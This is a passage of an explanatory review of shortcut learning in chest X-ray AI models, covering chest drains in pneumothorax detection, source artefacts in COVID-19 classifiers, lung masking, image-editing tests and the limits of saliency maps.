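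Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues in Munich found a similar contrast with more patients when they compared two versions of a model on 677 pneumothoraces, 170 of them undrained. The first version was trained with hand-drawn outlines of the collapse on fewer than half of its positive images, and had an AUC of 0.767 with drains and 0.601 without. A later version, trained with outlines on all of its positive images, had AUCs of 0.892 and 0.831. The gap shrank from 0.166 to 0.061 on the same test images, so the difficulty of those images alone cannot explain the larger gap.

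A commercial system from Harrison.ai also did well in subgroup tests. According to *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification*, it had an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and was "statistically non-inferior in all subgroups". A non-inferiority test here checks whether a subgroup's result is worse than the overall one by more than a margin chosen in advance.

### Drains in patients without pneumothorax

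In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) looked separately at the scores of patients with and without pneumothorax. Among patients without one, the size of the collapse cannot explain any difference in scores between those with a drain and those without.

The team reached drains through slice discovery, an automated search for groups of similar images on which a model performs unusually well or badly. Their version has four steps:

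1. Run the images through the trained diagnostic model and record the activations of its second-to-last layer, from which it calculates the final score.
2. Insert a small layer that compresses these activations to 128 numbers, and train only this layer on the diagnosis. This favours information that matters for the diagnosis.
3. Cluster the images by these numbers, separately for patients with and without the disease. The clustering method treats the data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and a statistical criterion sets the number of clouds.
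4. Find the best and worst clusters by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label (1 or 0). Repeatedly resampling the images in each cluster shows how uncertain its score is.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, so a patient with pneumothorax contributes a squared error of 0.01 if the predicted probability is 0.9 and 0.36 if it is 0.4. The score requires no alarm threshold and, unlike the AUC, can be calculated for a cluster in which every patient has the disease.

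Olesen and colleagues applied this to 50-layer networks trained on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. The best and worst clusters contained different shares of patients with drains, which suggested that the networks were using them. The team then compared the predicted probabilities directly. Patients with a drain had higher probabilities of pneumothorax than patients without one, in both sexes and whether or not they had a pneumothorax. Brier scores were worst for pneumothorax patients without a drain and for patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. (One sentence in the paper gives the drain shares of the worst clusters the other way round, which conflicts with these scores and looks like a slip.)

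The result for patients without pneumothorax comes from CheXpert, because the manual ChestX-ray14 labels cover only images with pneumothorax. The 972 labelled CheXpert images that Olesen and colleagues used include patients with and without pneumothorax, although the original paper says the labels it shares cover only pneumothorax cases.

Together with the Munich results, this is strong evidence that these models use drains or something closely associated with them. It is not proof, because a patient with a drain but no pneumothorax may have fluid around the lung, a recent operation or a little remaining air, any of which could raise the score. Only a test that changes the drain and leaves the patient otherwise the same could exclude these explanations.

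### The gap between men and women

Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray models perform differently for men and women, even after training on equal numbers of both. Olesen and colleagues suggest that the gap for pneumothorax is partly due to how many men and women have drains. Some of these researchers had worked on a previous study that rejected an obvious explanation, breast tissue.

| Group | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
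|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

In CheXpert, drains are about equally common in men and women with pneumothorax, but among patients without it, they are more common in men. A drain is therefore a less reliable sign of pneumothorax in men. A detector that uses only the presence of a drain would have an AUC of 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women, by the formula given earlier.

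Olesen and colleagues compared AUCs for men and women on CheXpert over ten splits of the data. The AUCs differed significantly when chest drains kept their original distribution (p < 0.001), but not when drain prevalence was equal in the two sexes (p > 0.1). They conclude that drains cause a large part of the gap.

The direction of the change supports this conclusion, but the non-significant result means only that the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. The model may still perform differently for men and women. Balancing the groups may also have reduced the number of test images, which would make a real difference harder to detect. An estimate of the gap before and after balancing, with a confidence interval for the change, would show how much of the gap drains explain. The ten runs also reuse patients, so the p-values are less reliable than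 they would be for independent samples.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues' results suggest that something besides drains contributes to the gap between the sexes. They found generally higher AUCs for women in separate comparisons where either all pneumothorax patients had a drain or none did, and no patient without pneumothorax had one. Differences in drain prevalence could not have produced the gap in those comparisons. However, the test groups were small and the difference was not tested for significance, so the results are a reason to be cautious about the drain explanation but do not refute it. Olesen and colleagues themselves note that accompanying diseases also differed between their best and worst clusters.

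### ECG cables and atelectasis

Slice discovery can also suggest artefacts that nobody has labelled. Olesen and colleagues repeated their search for atelectasis and looked through the images in the best and worst clusters. ECG cables seemed to be the main difference. To check, they labelled 100 random images from each of the four clusters.

| Patients | Images with ECG cables, best cluster | Images with ECG cables, worst cluster |
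|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| Without atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

The model did best on atelectasis patients with cables and on other patients without them, as one would expect if cables raised its atelectasis score.

The percentages describe only the extreme clusters, so they do not show how common cables are among all patients or how much cables affect an average prediction. The researchers, who are not radiologists, also formed the hypothesis by looking at these clusters before labelling them. Patients on a heart monitor are more likely to be in bed and to have a portable AP image, so the model may have responded to posture or projection instead. Cables are therefore a likely shortcut for others to test.

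### How many pneumothorax patients have a drain?

Estimates of the share of pneumothorax images in ChestX-ray14 that show a chest drain vary widely. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 80% of their pneumothorax images, and the share is the same in Graf and colleagues' test set. Olesen and colleagues, using non-expert labels, found drains in 43% of pneumothorax images for women and 50% for men.

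The difference is too large to come from the 166 images that Cheplygina and colleagues dropped because at least one annotator was uncertain. Even if all 166 had contained a drain, the share with drains would rise to at most about 52%.

If the true share were 80%, the annotators would have missed roughly 40% of all drains while feeling certain of their labels. That is unlikely, because the detector trained on those labels agreed well with the radiologist's labels on other images.

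A difference between the patients is more plausible, since the two sets of labels have no patients in common. Repeat images of treated patients can also create a large difference by raising the share of images that show a drain. If five patients with a drain have four X-rays each and five patients without one have a single X-ray each, half the patients have a drain, but 80% of the images show one.

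The 80% figure also fits poorly with the AUCs from the original audit. If all three AUCs were calculated with the same negatives, the overall AUC should be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, not 0.87. An overall AUC of 0.87 would correspond to drains in about 59% of the pneumothorax images. Either the comparisons used different negatives, or drains were present in less than 80% of the pneumothorax images used to calculate the AUCs. By the same check, Graf and colleagues' figures are consistent to within rounding.

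The disagreement affects how much an overall AUC overstates performance on patients without drains, but it does not change the AUC within each group. Olesen and colleagues cite it as a reason to treat their own drain labels with caution.

### Models trained on images and reports

The models discussed so far learned from disease labels. A newer type, based on a method called CLIP, learns from X-rays paired with their reports. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, another does the same for the text, and training makes the two lists similar when the image and report match. Because radiologists mention drains in reports about pneumothorax, such a model could link the two without being trained on pneumothorax labels.

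Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six of these models without further training. They measured how similar each image was to the phrases "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings" and converted the two similarities into a probability. The table gives the pneumothorax results for the Boston images, with and without drains combined.

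| Model | AUC for pneumothorax, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.88 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.88 |
| CheXzero | 0.80 |
| BioViL | 0.72 |
| BioViL-T | 0.66 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.45 |

The team compared results with and without drains on ChestX-ray14, using an adjusted area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). The AUPRC summarises what share of flagged images are correct as the model flags more of the true cases. The adjusted score is 1 − log(AUPRC)/log(prevalence), so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five of the six models scored between 0.09 and 0.30 higher with drains than without.

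CXR-CLIP was the exception. Its AUC on the Boston images was below 0.5, so it probably showed no gap because it could not recognise pneumothorax with or without a drain. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that all six models did worse without drains.

A gap of up to 0.30 suggests that learning from reports does not prevent the shortcut, but the objections about size and severity that applied to the older models apply here too. The drain labels also limit what the test can show. Sourget and colleagues had hand-made drain labels only for pneumothorax cases and used a drain detector to label the rest, as did *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. Such detectors make mistakes, and the one in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), which tested a remedy, had an AUC of 0.84 on only 60 test images.

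All six models were also poorly calibrated, although MedImageInsight did better than the others. For MedCLIP, CheXzero and CXR-CLIP, nearly all probabilities were close to 0.5, possibly because of how similarities were converted to probabilities. Without a scaling factor, two similarities that differ by 0.1 produce a probability of only 0.525. MedCLIP and CheXzero still ranked patients reasonably well, but a doctor could not interpret their probabilities as a patient's risk.

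Sourget and colleagues call for similar tests of generative models, which answer questions or write reports. No one seems to have compared such models' results in patients with and without drains yet. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) evaluates four of these models on 6,048 ChestX-ray14 items. Two of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-7B, identified none of the 432 pneumothorax cases. They would show no gap between patients with and without drains, because they miss every case in both groups.

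The other two, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B, recognised the pneumothorax in a sample image and described the edge of the collapsed lung. These descriptions do not show what the models based their answers on, because a model could detect a drain and still produce the usual wording of a pneumothorax report.

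## Altering the images to see whether the answer changes

Comparing patients with and without a chest drain is inconclusive because the two groups also differ in other ways. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing one feature of an image, such as a marker, and running the trained model on both the original and the altered copy. The patient, the disease and the machine stay the same, so any difference in output must come from the edit.

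A change in the model's answer may not come from the feature the researchers meant to alter. Software that paints out a drain may also smooth away the edge of the collapsed lung beside it. An edit can also produce an image unlike any in the training data, such as a chest with black holes in place of the lungs, and the model's output for that image may reveal little about how it handles ordinary ones. A control edit, which is a change of similar size and kind that leaves the feature alone, helps with both problems by showing how strongly the model reacts to editing itself.

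### COVID-19 models with a separate source for each answer

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when laboratory testing could not keep up with demand, many research groups trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays. They often took images of infected patients from one source and images of everyone else from another. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) point out in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* that in several of these studies the comparison images showed children aged one to five with pneumonia, while the average COVID-19 patient was over 40. A network could therefore separate the two groups by ribcage size.

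DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt COVID-19 detection models to find out what the models had learned. Their paper, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, appeared as a preprint in 2020 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. The first of their two pairs of datasets followed the common practice of the time. The images of infected patients came from a collection of 408 images taken from scientific publications and websites, and the comparison images came from ChestX-ray14, whose images all predate the pandemic.

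Only 312 of the 408 web images showed COVID-19, so the source did not quite determine the diagnosis. Still, a detector that recognised the web collection without using any information about the lungs would flag all the positive images and only 96 of about 112,000 negative ones. By the formula given earlier for a drain detector, its AUC would be 0.9996.

The second pair combined 1,596 images from BIMCV-COVID-19+, all positive, with 96,270 images from PadChest, all negative, so a model could reach a perfect AUC just by identifying the source of each image. PadChest comes from one hospital and BIMCV-COVID-19+ from several, and they cover different years. The pair had looked safer because both collections came from the Valencia region of Spain and were published by the same research team.

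DeGrave and colleagues trained 121-layer networks on one pair and tested them on unseen images from that pair and on the other pair.

| Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Web collection and ChestX-ray14 | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| BIMCV-COVID-19+ and PadChest | 0.992 | 0.76 |

DeGrave and colleagues summarise this as a loss of half the performance. The networks lost 60% of their advantage over the chance level of 0.5 with the first training pair and 47% with the second. Using images from a single region did not prevent the loss.

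A drop of this size can also have causes other than artefacts. Authors tend to publish striking images, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labelled positive may have had normal-looking lungs. The team therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting a patient as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of the disease. The external AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.74, which is within the variation between training runs.

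Another possibility was that large networks are especially prone to learning irrelevant details. The team tried the simpler AlexNet, a linear classifier that used fixed features from a network trained on everyday photographs, and a network with COVID-19 as its only output instead of one of fifteen. None had an external AUC above 0.75. This fits the earlier account of shortcut learning, since a simple model should be at least as likely as a complex one to use an easy cue.

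### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

The AUCs suggest that the networks used the source of the images, but they don't show how the networks recognised it. DeGrave and colleagues edited two features that saliency maps had highlighted: the laterality markers, whose style differed between the sources, and the patients' shoulders, which tended to lie at the upper border of the positive images and slightly lower in the negative ones.

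They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of disease. A log odds of 0 means a probability of 50%, and each increase of 2.3 multiplies the odds by about ten. The probabilities below are calculated from the log odds in the paper's main examples.

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the marker of a negative one | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
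| Negative image receives the marker of a positive one | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 50% |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

As a control for the markers, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size between the two images. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. For the shoulders, the team moved 1,000 random patches to the same corners, and again only four had a larger effect.

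A new marker thus raised the model's predicted probability of COVID-19 from one in a million to one in two, although nothing in the lungs had changed. This is direct evidence that the model used the marker. The positive image still received a probability of almost 99% without its marker, so the model must also have used other features. Moving the shoulders multiplied the odds by more than 600 but left the probability below 1%, which would hardly change a diagnosis.

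The random patches control for the visible seams that pasting leaves. They are a weaker control for the marker, because a random patch seldom contains a bright letter. The model might react to any bright object in an unexpected place. Swapping markers between two images from the same source would test whether the marker's style matters. The figures describe single images, with more examples in the supplement, so they do not show how much markers contribute to the model's scores on average.

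### Turning a negative image into a positive one

A researcher can only swap features that someone has already noticed. To look for others, DeGrave and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They used a version called CycleGAN, which trains two generators together. One makes COVID-negative images resemble positive ones, and the other does the reverse. Training also requires an image converted there and back to match the original, which discourages the generators from producing an image of a different patient.

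The generators made the lungs whiter when they added COVID-19 and darker when they removed it, as a radiologist would expect. They also frequently added or erased markers and written annotations and changed the brightness of the image borders. The diagnostic networks reliably assigned the converted images to the new class.

The result supports the claim that the altered features were together enough to reverse the decision. DeGrave and colleagues draw a slightly stronger conclusion, that the generators had altered most of the features their networks relied on. The lungs, markers and borders changed in the same image, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. A generator also learns differences between two sets of images that a particular diagnostic model may not use. The conversions are therefore most useful for suggesting features to edit separately, as in the marker swap.

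### Shortcuts that can pass an external test

DeGrave and colleagues warn that some of the remaining external AUC may also come from shortcuts. Networks they trained to recognise a patient's sex or the X-ray projection performed almost as well on the other pair of datasets, with AUCs of at least 0.949, so a COVID-19 model could use either cue in both pairs.

To help a model in both pairs of datasets, a feature must be recognisable in both and associated with the disease in the same direction. The published counts suggest that the direction differs for projection. In the Spanish pair, 58% of the positive images and 5% of the negative ones were AP. In the first pair, at most 34% of the positive images and 40% of the negative ones were AP. A model that learned to associate AP images with COVID-19 in the Spanish data would be misled in the first pair. Men were somewhat more common in the COVID-19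 collection of both pairs, but a model that used only sex would have an AUC of about 0.54.

Patient positioning is a better candidate, because the average images differed in a similar way between positive and negative patients in both pairs. The team's conclusion that only a minority of the performance reflects real signs of COVID-19 is therefore plausible, but the exact share is unknown.

The design of the datasets also limits attempts to correct the shortcut. A common correction trains a network to ignore an image's source, but if the source and the diagnosis coincide, the network must ignore the diagnosis too. Janizek made this point in the University of Washington's *Allen School researchers discover medical AI models rely on shortcuts* (2021), explaining that such techniques help only with weaker associations.

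These models probably did not harm many patients. The trade publication Imaging Technology News reported that several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but that it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests.

### Removing the lungs

Hiding the anatomy is a cruder edit, but researchers can do it without suspecting a particular artefact. If a model still detects a lung disease with the lungs covered, it must be using something else in the image.

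Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mask of Truth* with 93,203 frontal images from PadChest and five diseases. They used lung outlines that software had drawn for an earlier dataset, and prepared five versions of every image:

- the full image
- the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the image with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out
- the lungs alone, cut out along their outline
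- the rectangle around the lungs alone

The researchers trained a separate set of networks on each version and tested every set on all five. On the kind of image they were trained on, all the networks detected effusion with an AUC between 0.85 and 0.93, and those trained without the rectangle around the lungs still reached at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the X-ray projection had an AUC of 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the outer parts of the image contained more information than these three facts.

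For all five diseases, the networks trained on full images did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. When the lungs were cut out along their outline and shown alone, the networks performed close to or below chance for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia.

The cut-out lungs may have been too unfamiliar to the networks, so poor results on them don't prove that the networks ignored the lungs. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, the internal activations for a pair of lungs on a black background had an average similarity of 0.76 to those for the full image, compared with 0.90 for an image with the lungs blacked out. The networks also did much better when they received the whole rectangle around the lungs. Sourget and colleagues caution that such similarities are hard to interpret, because an image without lungs also shares more pixels with the original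 than the cut-out lungs do.

They then enlarged the masks step by step. As the lung cut-outs grew, performance came close to that on full images at an enlargement setting of 50, for images 512 pixels wide. Much of the missing information therefore lay near the lungs, although some may have come from the border of the image. When they enlarged the black area instead, the largest drop for most diseases came at a setting of 100 or more, when most of the image was already covered. The AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until the whole image was covered.

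### Real signs outside the lungs

Some of this success with the lungs blacked out is medically legitimate. An enlarged heart remains visible, so a network can still detect cardiomegaly. Software that traces the dark, air-filled area may leave the white fluid of an effusion outside its outline, where it stays visible. Outlines that follow the heart and the diaphragm also miss the parts of the lungs that lie behind them. A large pneumothorax can push the heart and windpipe to one side, and this shift is visible between the lungs.

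The shape of the black area can also be a clue. If fluid fills the bottom of one lung, the lung's outline is shorter on that side, and the black area has the same shape. Sourget and colleagues showed how easily networks exploit such clues in a parallel experiment on glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors assess at the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. When they slightly enlarged the cut-out disc in the images with glaucoma and left the healthy ones unchanged, the AUC of a network trained on such cut-outs rose to 1. Blacking out a rectangle around the lungs removes their shape, but the rectangle's size and proportions still depend on the patient's anatomy.

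The team showed 75 PadChest images to a radiology resident with five years of experience to test how much a doctor could see. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five diseases, of which the resident found two. One was cardiomegaly, and both were in images where the lungs had been removed along their outline. This makes it less likely that the networks relied mainly on obvious signs outside the lungs. It does not rule out faint signs, because radiologists have no practice in reading a chest without lungs, and only one person took part.

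The researchers also expected networks trained on images without the lungs to do badly on images from another hospital, because shortcuts often work only in the dataset that contains them. They tested all the networks on 22,004 full images from ChestX-ray14. For comparison, the first row of the table gives results for the model without images, which they tested only on PadChest.

| What the model received in training | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Effusion | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax |
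|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year, sex and projection (tested on PadChest) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Full image | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Only the rectangle around the lungs | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Only the lungs | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| All but the rectangle | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| All but the lungs | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

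The networks trained without lungs did poorly, as expected, but so did those trained on the lungs alone. Both were trained only on masked images, then tested on full images from a new hospital. A fairer test would have masked the American images in the same way as the Spanish ones. Only the row for full images is free of this mismatch, and its AUCs are modest too. The pneumothorax column is the least informative because PadChest has so few cases to train on.

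### Cropping to the lungs

Cropping removes the corners and edges, where most markers and text appear, and leaves a fairly ordinary picture of the chest. Ben Ahmed and colleagues tested whether it would stop COVID-19 models from relying on where an image came from. They used 655 images of COVID-19 patients from Spain, Germany and Arkansas, and 1,069 images of patients with other kinds of pneumonia from ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and PadChest. Software cropped each image to a rectangle around the lungs. The team then adjusted a small part of a 50-layer network, already trained to classify everyday photographs, to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia.

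In one experiment, all the COVID-19 training images came from Germany and all the pneumonia images from the NIH. The AUC was 1.00 on unseen images from these two sources and 0.38 on images from the other sources. In a second experiment, both groups came from the Valencia region, and the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.63.

The perfect internal score is suspicious because COVID-19 and other pneumonias look alike on an X-ray, and radiologists do not routinely diagnose COVID-19 from the image alone. Telling German images from American ones is much easier. An external AUC below 0.5 also fits the explanation that the network learned to distinguish the two sources. Such a network must place images from any new source somewhere between them, and it will do worse than chance if the new COVID-19 images look more like the NIH's than the new pneumonia images do.

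Ben Ahmed and colleagues inferred the shortcut from the drop in performance, without training a network to identify the source of their cropped images. Dack and Dai did train such a network, on other datasets, and it identified the source of almost every cropped image. Cropping therefore removes the most visible artefacts but leaves other clues to the source, which may include the processing of the image, the patient's posture or the severity of the illness. Ben Ahmed and colleagues also suggest that a hospital might use one particular machine for its COVID-19 ward, but they had no record of the machines and could not check.

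On the external images from Arkansas, a network trained with the Spanish COVID-19 images was 88% accurate, and one trained with the German images was 68% accurate. Further training on 80 images each from the Spanish COVID-19 collection and CheXpert raised accuracy on those sources. This improvement is ambiguous, because a network can adapt to a new source by learning that source's shortcuts. Heat maps of the network before and after the further training did not show whether this had happened.

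### Adding a disease with an image generator

Blacking out the lungs or cropping the image changes a lot at once, but newer image generators can make smaller, more natural-looking changes. Cooke and colleagues built RoentMod, which edits an X-ray according to a short text such as "right upper lobe mass".

RoentMod is a diffusion model, a type of model trained to remove random noise from images in many small steps, guided by a description of what they show. To edit an X-ray, RoentMod adds a moderate amount of noise, which blurs the details but keeps the general anatomy, and then removes the noise guided by the new text. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how far the result may depart from the original, and the team chose 0.4 after a radiologist reviewed trial images. RoentMod's ability to generate chest X-rays comes from RoentGen, an image generator that other researchers had trained on the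 MIMIC-CXR images from Boston.

The team used RoentMod to add eight findings, one at a time, to each of 100 normal Boston X-rays, producing 800 edited images. A radiologist and a radiology resident each rated 400 of them without knowing which finding RoentMod should have added. They considered 745 images (93%) realistic. The intended finding was visible in 99% of the images for a hernia or a lung mass, 97% for oedema, 93% for effusion, 92% for cardiomegaly and 89% for pneumonia. RoentMod was less reliable for emphysema (76%) and small nodules (70%), and the team left these out of the later experiments. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the readers saw no unedited images, so the 93% rated realistic may be too high.

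The edits also changed more than intended. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images to which RoentMod had added oedema, which makes medical sense because heart failure often causes both. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for every other finding, and oedema appeared in half of the images that should have shown only nodules.

Cooke and colleagues then ran four publicly available models on normal X-rays and their edited versions. Two came from the TorchXRayVision software library, one trained on several datasets and the other only on ChestX-ray14. The other two, ELIXR-B and Ark+, were foundation models. For each disease, the team converted a model's output to a percentile rank among its outputs for the whole dataset and recorded how far the edit moved that percentile.

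Adding one disease raised the scores for others in all four models. In ELIXR-B, the scores for pneumonia and oedema rose by 58 to 75 percentile points when RoentMod added a different finding. Ark+ was affected least overall, but adding a lung mass raised its scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 points. In the TorchXRayVision model trained on several datasets, adding a mass, effusion, cardiomegaly or oedema strongly affected all the scores. The model trained only on ChestX-ray14 was less affected.

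The team attributes these changes to shortcuts, in which a model treats any sign of illness as evidence for every disease. Some of the changes are correct, however. If an edit meant to add a mass also enlarges the heart, the score for cardiomegaly should rise. Percentiles can also exaggerate a small change. Normal X-rays have low, closely spaced scores, so a slight increase may move an image past many others.

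Both foundation models also tended to find oedema whichever disease RoentMod had added. The models may be using other diseases as a shortcut to oedema, or the generator may leave a slight haze that resembles fluid in the lungs. To distinguish these explanations, the team could run each normal X-ray through RoentMod with a text that describes a normal chest, then subtract any change in the scores from the changes seen after adding a disease. Cooke and colleagues note that edited images may contain subtle changes that human readers cannot see.

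### Training on the edited images

Edited images can also be used to train models. Cooke and colleagues generated normal chest X-rays, used RoentMod to add diseases to them, and trained a new model on 136,000 synthetic images and 65,315 real ones from ChestX-ray14. The synthetic images show the same chest with and without a given disease, so features that stay the same, such as the shape of the ribs, cannot help the model detect that disease.

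The researchers had to decide how to label the diseases that RoentMod had not been asked to add, since it often added some of them anyway. They used the rates from the reader study. If the readers had found cardiomegaly in 40% of the images edited to show a mass, for example, such an image would receive a cardiomegaly label of 0.4.

The new model's AUC was 3% to 19% higher than that of the TorchXRayVision model trained on real ChestX-ray14 images, when tested on unseen ChestX-ray14 images and on MIMIC-CXR. In the external tests on PadChest and CheXpert, its AUC was 1% to 11% higher for five of the six diseases, but models trained on much larger real datasets did better than the new model in these tests.

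The improvement on ChestX-ray14 may be an underestimate, because the older model was probably trained on some of the test images. The MIMIC-CXR result is less independent than it looks, because the generator was trained on those images. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from removing shortcuts. The new model was trained on twice as many synthetic images as real ones, and additional images can improve a model for other reasons. Training the same network on the real images alone, and again with synthetic images that were not in matched pairs, would separate these effects.

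When the team repeated the editing test, the new model's scores for diseases that RoentMod had not added rose much less than the older models' scores had. It still overestimated pneumonia in images with an added mass, and cardiomegaly in those with added oedema. It had also learned a mild shortcut in the opposite direction, because RoentMod had added only one disease to each training image. The model treated one disease as evidence against another, so it tended to underestimate the second in patients who had both, who are common in hospitals.

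### Editing the drain itself

RoentMod adds diseases, not drains or markers, so these results show how an edit can expose a shortcut but do not test the artefacts that matter most for pneumothorax. Other diffusion tools come closer to doing so. According to Cooke and colleagues, RadEdit confines each change to an area marked by hand, which reduces unrelated changes such as the addition of a device that was not in the original image. According to Sourget and colleagues, Weng and colleagues let software choose the area and use the edited images to detect shortcuts and measure their effect.

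With such a tool, researchers could remove the drain from an image of a treated pneumothorax without changing the collapsed lung. They could also add a drain to an image without pneumothorax to see whether the drain alone raises the score. These edits would answer the main objection to comparing groups of patients. As a control, they could redraw a strip of the same length elsewhere on the chest. A radiologist would have to confirm that the edit had left the edge of the lung intact.

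Counting the patients whose diagnosis changes would be more informative than reporting an average shift in log odds. If a model detects 90 of 100 pneumothoraces in images with a chest drain, but only 60 once the drains are edited out, a third of its correct detections depended on the drain. That 60% is not the detection rate to expect among patients who have not yet been treated, because a drain has usually let out some of the air by the time of the X-ray, and an untreated collapse may be larger and easier to see.

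## Inspecting what trained models respond to

Researchers can look for artefacts worth editing by mapping the image regions that affected the trained model's output or by examining the model's internal activations.

### How to read a saliency map

Grad-CAM, a widely used way of making saliency maps, works on the last convolutional layer of a network. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, applied it to a 121-layer network that they had trained on ChestX-ray14. Its last convolutional layer divides an image of 320 by 320 pixels into a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell has 1,024 activations, one for each visual pattern that the layer has learned to respond to. Grad-CAM turns them into a map in three steps:

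1. Give each pattern a weight, equal to how much the disease score rises when the pattern's activation rises, averaged over the grid.
2. In each cell, multiply every activation by its pattern's weight and add up the results.
3. Set negative totals to zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the X-ray.

In an invented example, only two patterns matter for pneumothorax, long bright lines and the edge of a collapsed lung, and each has a weight of 0.5. A drain produces an activation of 4 in one cell, and the lung edge produces an activation of 1 in another. The map then shows 2 at the drain and 0.5 at the lung edge. In networks like this one, which average the grid before the final layer, the score is the sum of the cell totals from step 2 plus a constant. If the constant is −1.5, the log odds are 1 and the probability of pneumothorax is 73%. Without the drain's contribution, the log odds would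 be −1 and the probability 27%.

Activations at a highlighted marker or drain raised the score, which suggests but does not prove that the model used that object. Each heatmap cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and also draws on pixels outside that square, so the model may have responded to something next to the marker. It might also reach the same diagnosis from the rest of the image. Swapping the marker, as DeGrave and colleagues did, is a more direct test.

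A model may be using a shortcut even when a saliency map highlights the lungs. Drains and ECG cables cross the lungs, and the noise and contrast typical of a manufacturer's machines are present there as much as anywhere else in the image. The map shows which region the model responded to, but not which property of that region. Saliency maps can reveal an unsuspected artefact, such as the metal tokens in Zech and colleagues' heat maps, but only if it occupies a small area and someone recognises it.

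### Do misplaced maps reveal wrong answers?

Developers often display a saliency map beside each prediction, assuming that a doctor will notice when it highlights the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the highlighted area's position helps identify wrong answers at a new hospital. They trained the 121-layer network and a vision transformer on ChestX-ray14 images and evaluated each on 303,768 decisions, covering 12 findings in 25,554 images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi (the VinDr-CXR collection). When a model reported a finding, it was wrong 47% to 66% of the time, depending on the model and the hospital.

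To define the thoracic region, software outlined the lungs and heart in each image. The team drew the smallest convex shape around these outlines, extended it at the lower corners, where fluid collects, and widened it slightly. On average, at least 96% of the area that radiologists had marked for a finding lay inside this region. The team then calculated

enrichment = (share of the map's total inside the region) / (share of the image that the region covers).

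A map spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1. If the region covers 55% of the image and contains 88% of the map's total, the enrichment is 1.6, which is typical for the 121-layer network.

If misplaced maps revealed errors, wrong flags would have lower enrichment than correct ones. The table shows how well enrichment and the model's confidence separated correct from wrong flags for the 121-layer network. Confidence is the distance between the model's score and its threshold.

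| Test images | AUC of enrichment | AUC of confidence | Change in AUC from adding enrichment to an error detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| CheXpert | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

The error detector in the last column combined the model's confidence with how closely its predictions for an image and its mirror image agreed. The team calibrated it on NIH patients, as a developer would before selling software to other hospitals. Enrichment was no more useful for the vision transformer, and the confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011 for either model at any hospital.

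In Hanoi, enrichment made the detector worse. Among NIH patients with similar confidence, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, such flags were less often wrong. Two other explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, showed the same reversal for the 121-layer network. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to the mix of findings, because enrichment was close to chance within single findings at both sites. Some of the NIH "errors" may also have been real findings that the report-based labels missed.

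The maps often missed the disease too. Across 520 findings in CheXpert images, the brightest point of the map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time with the 121-layer network and 38.1% with the vision transformer. When other radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

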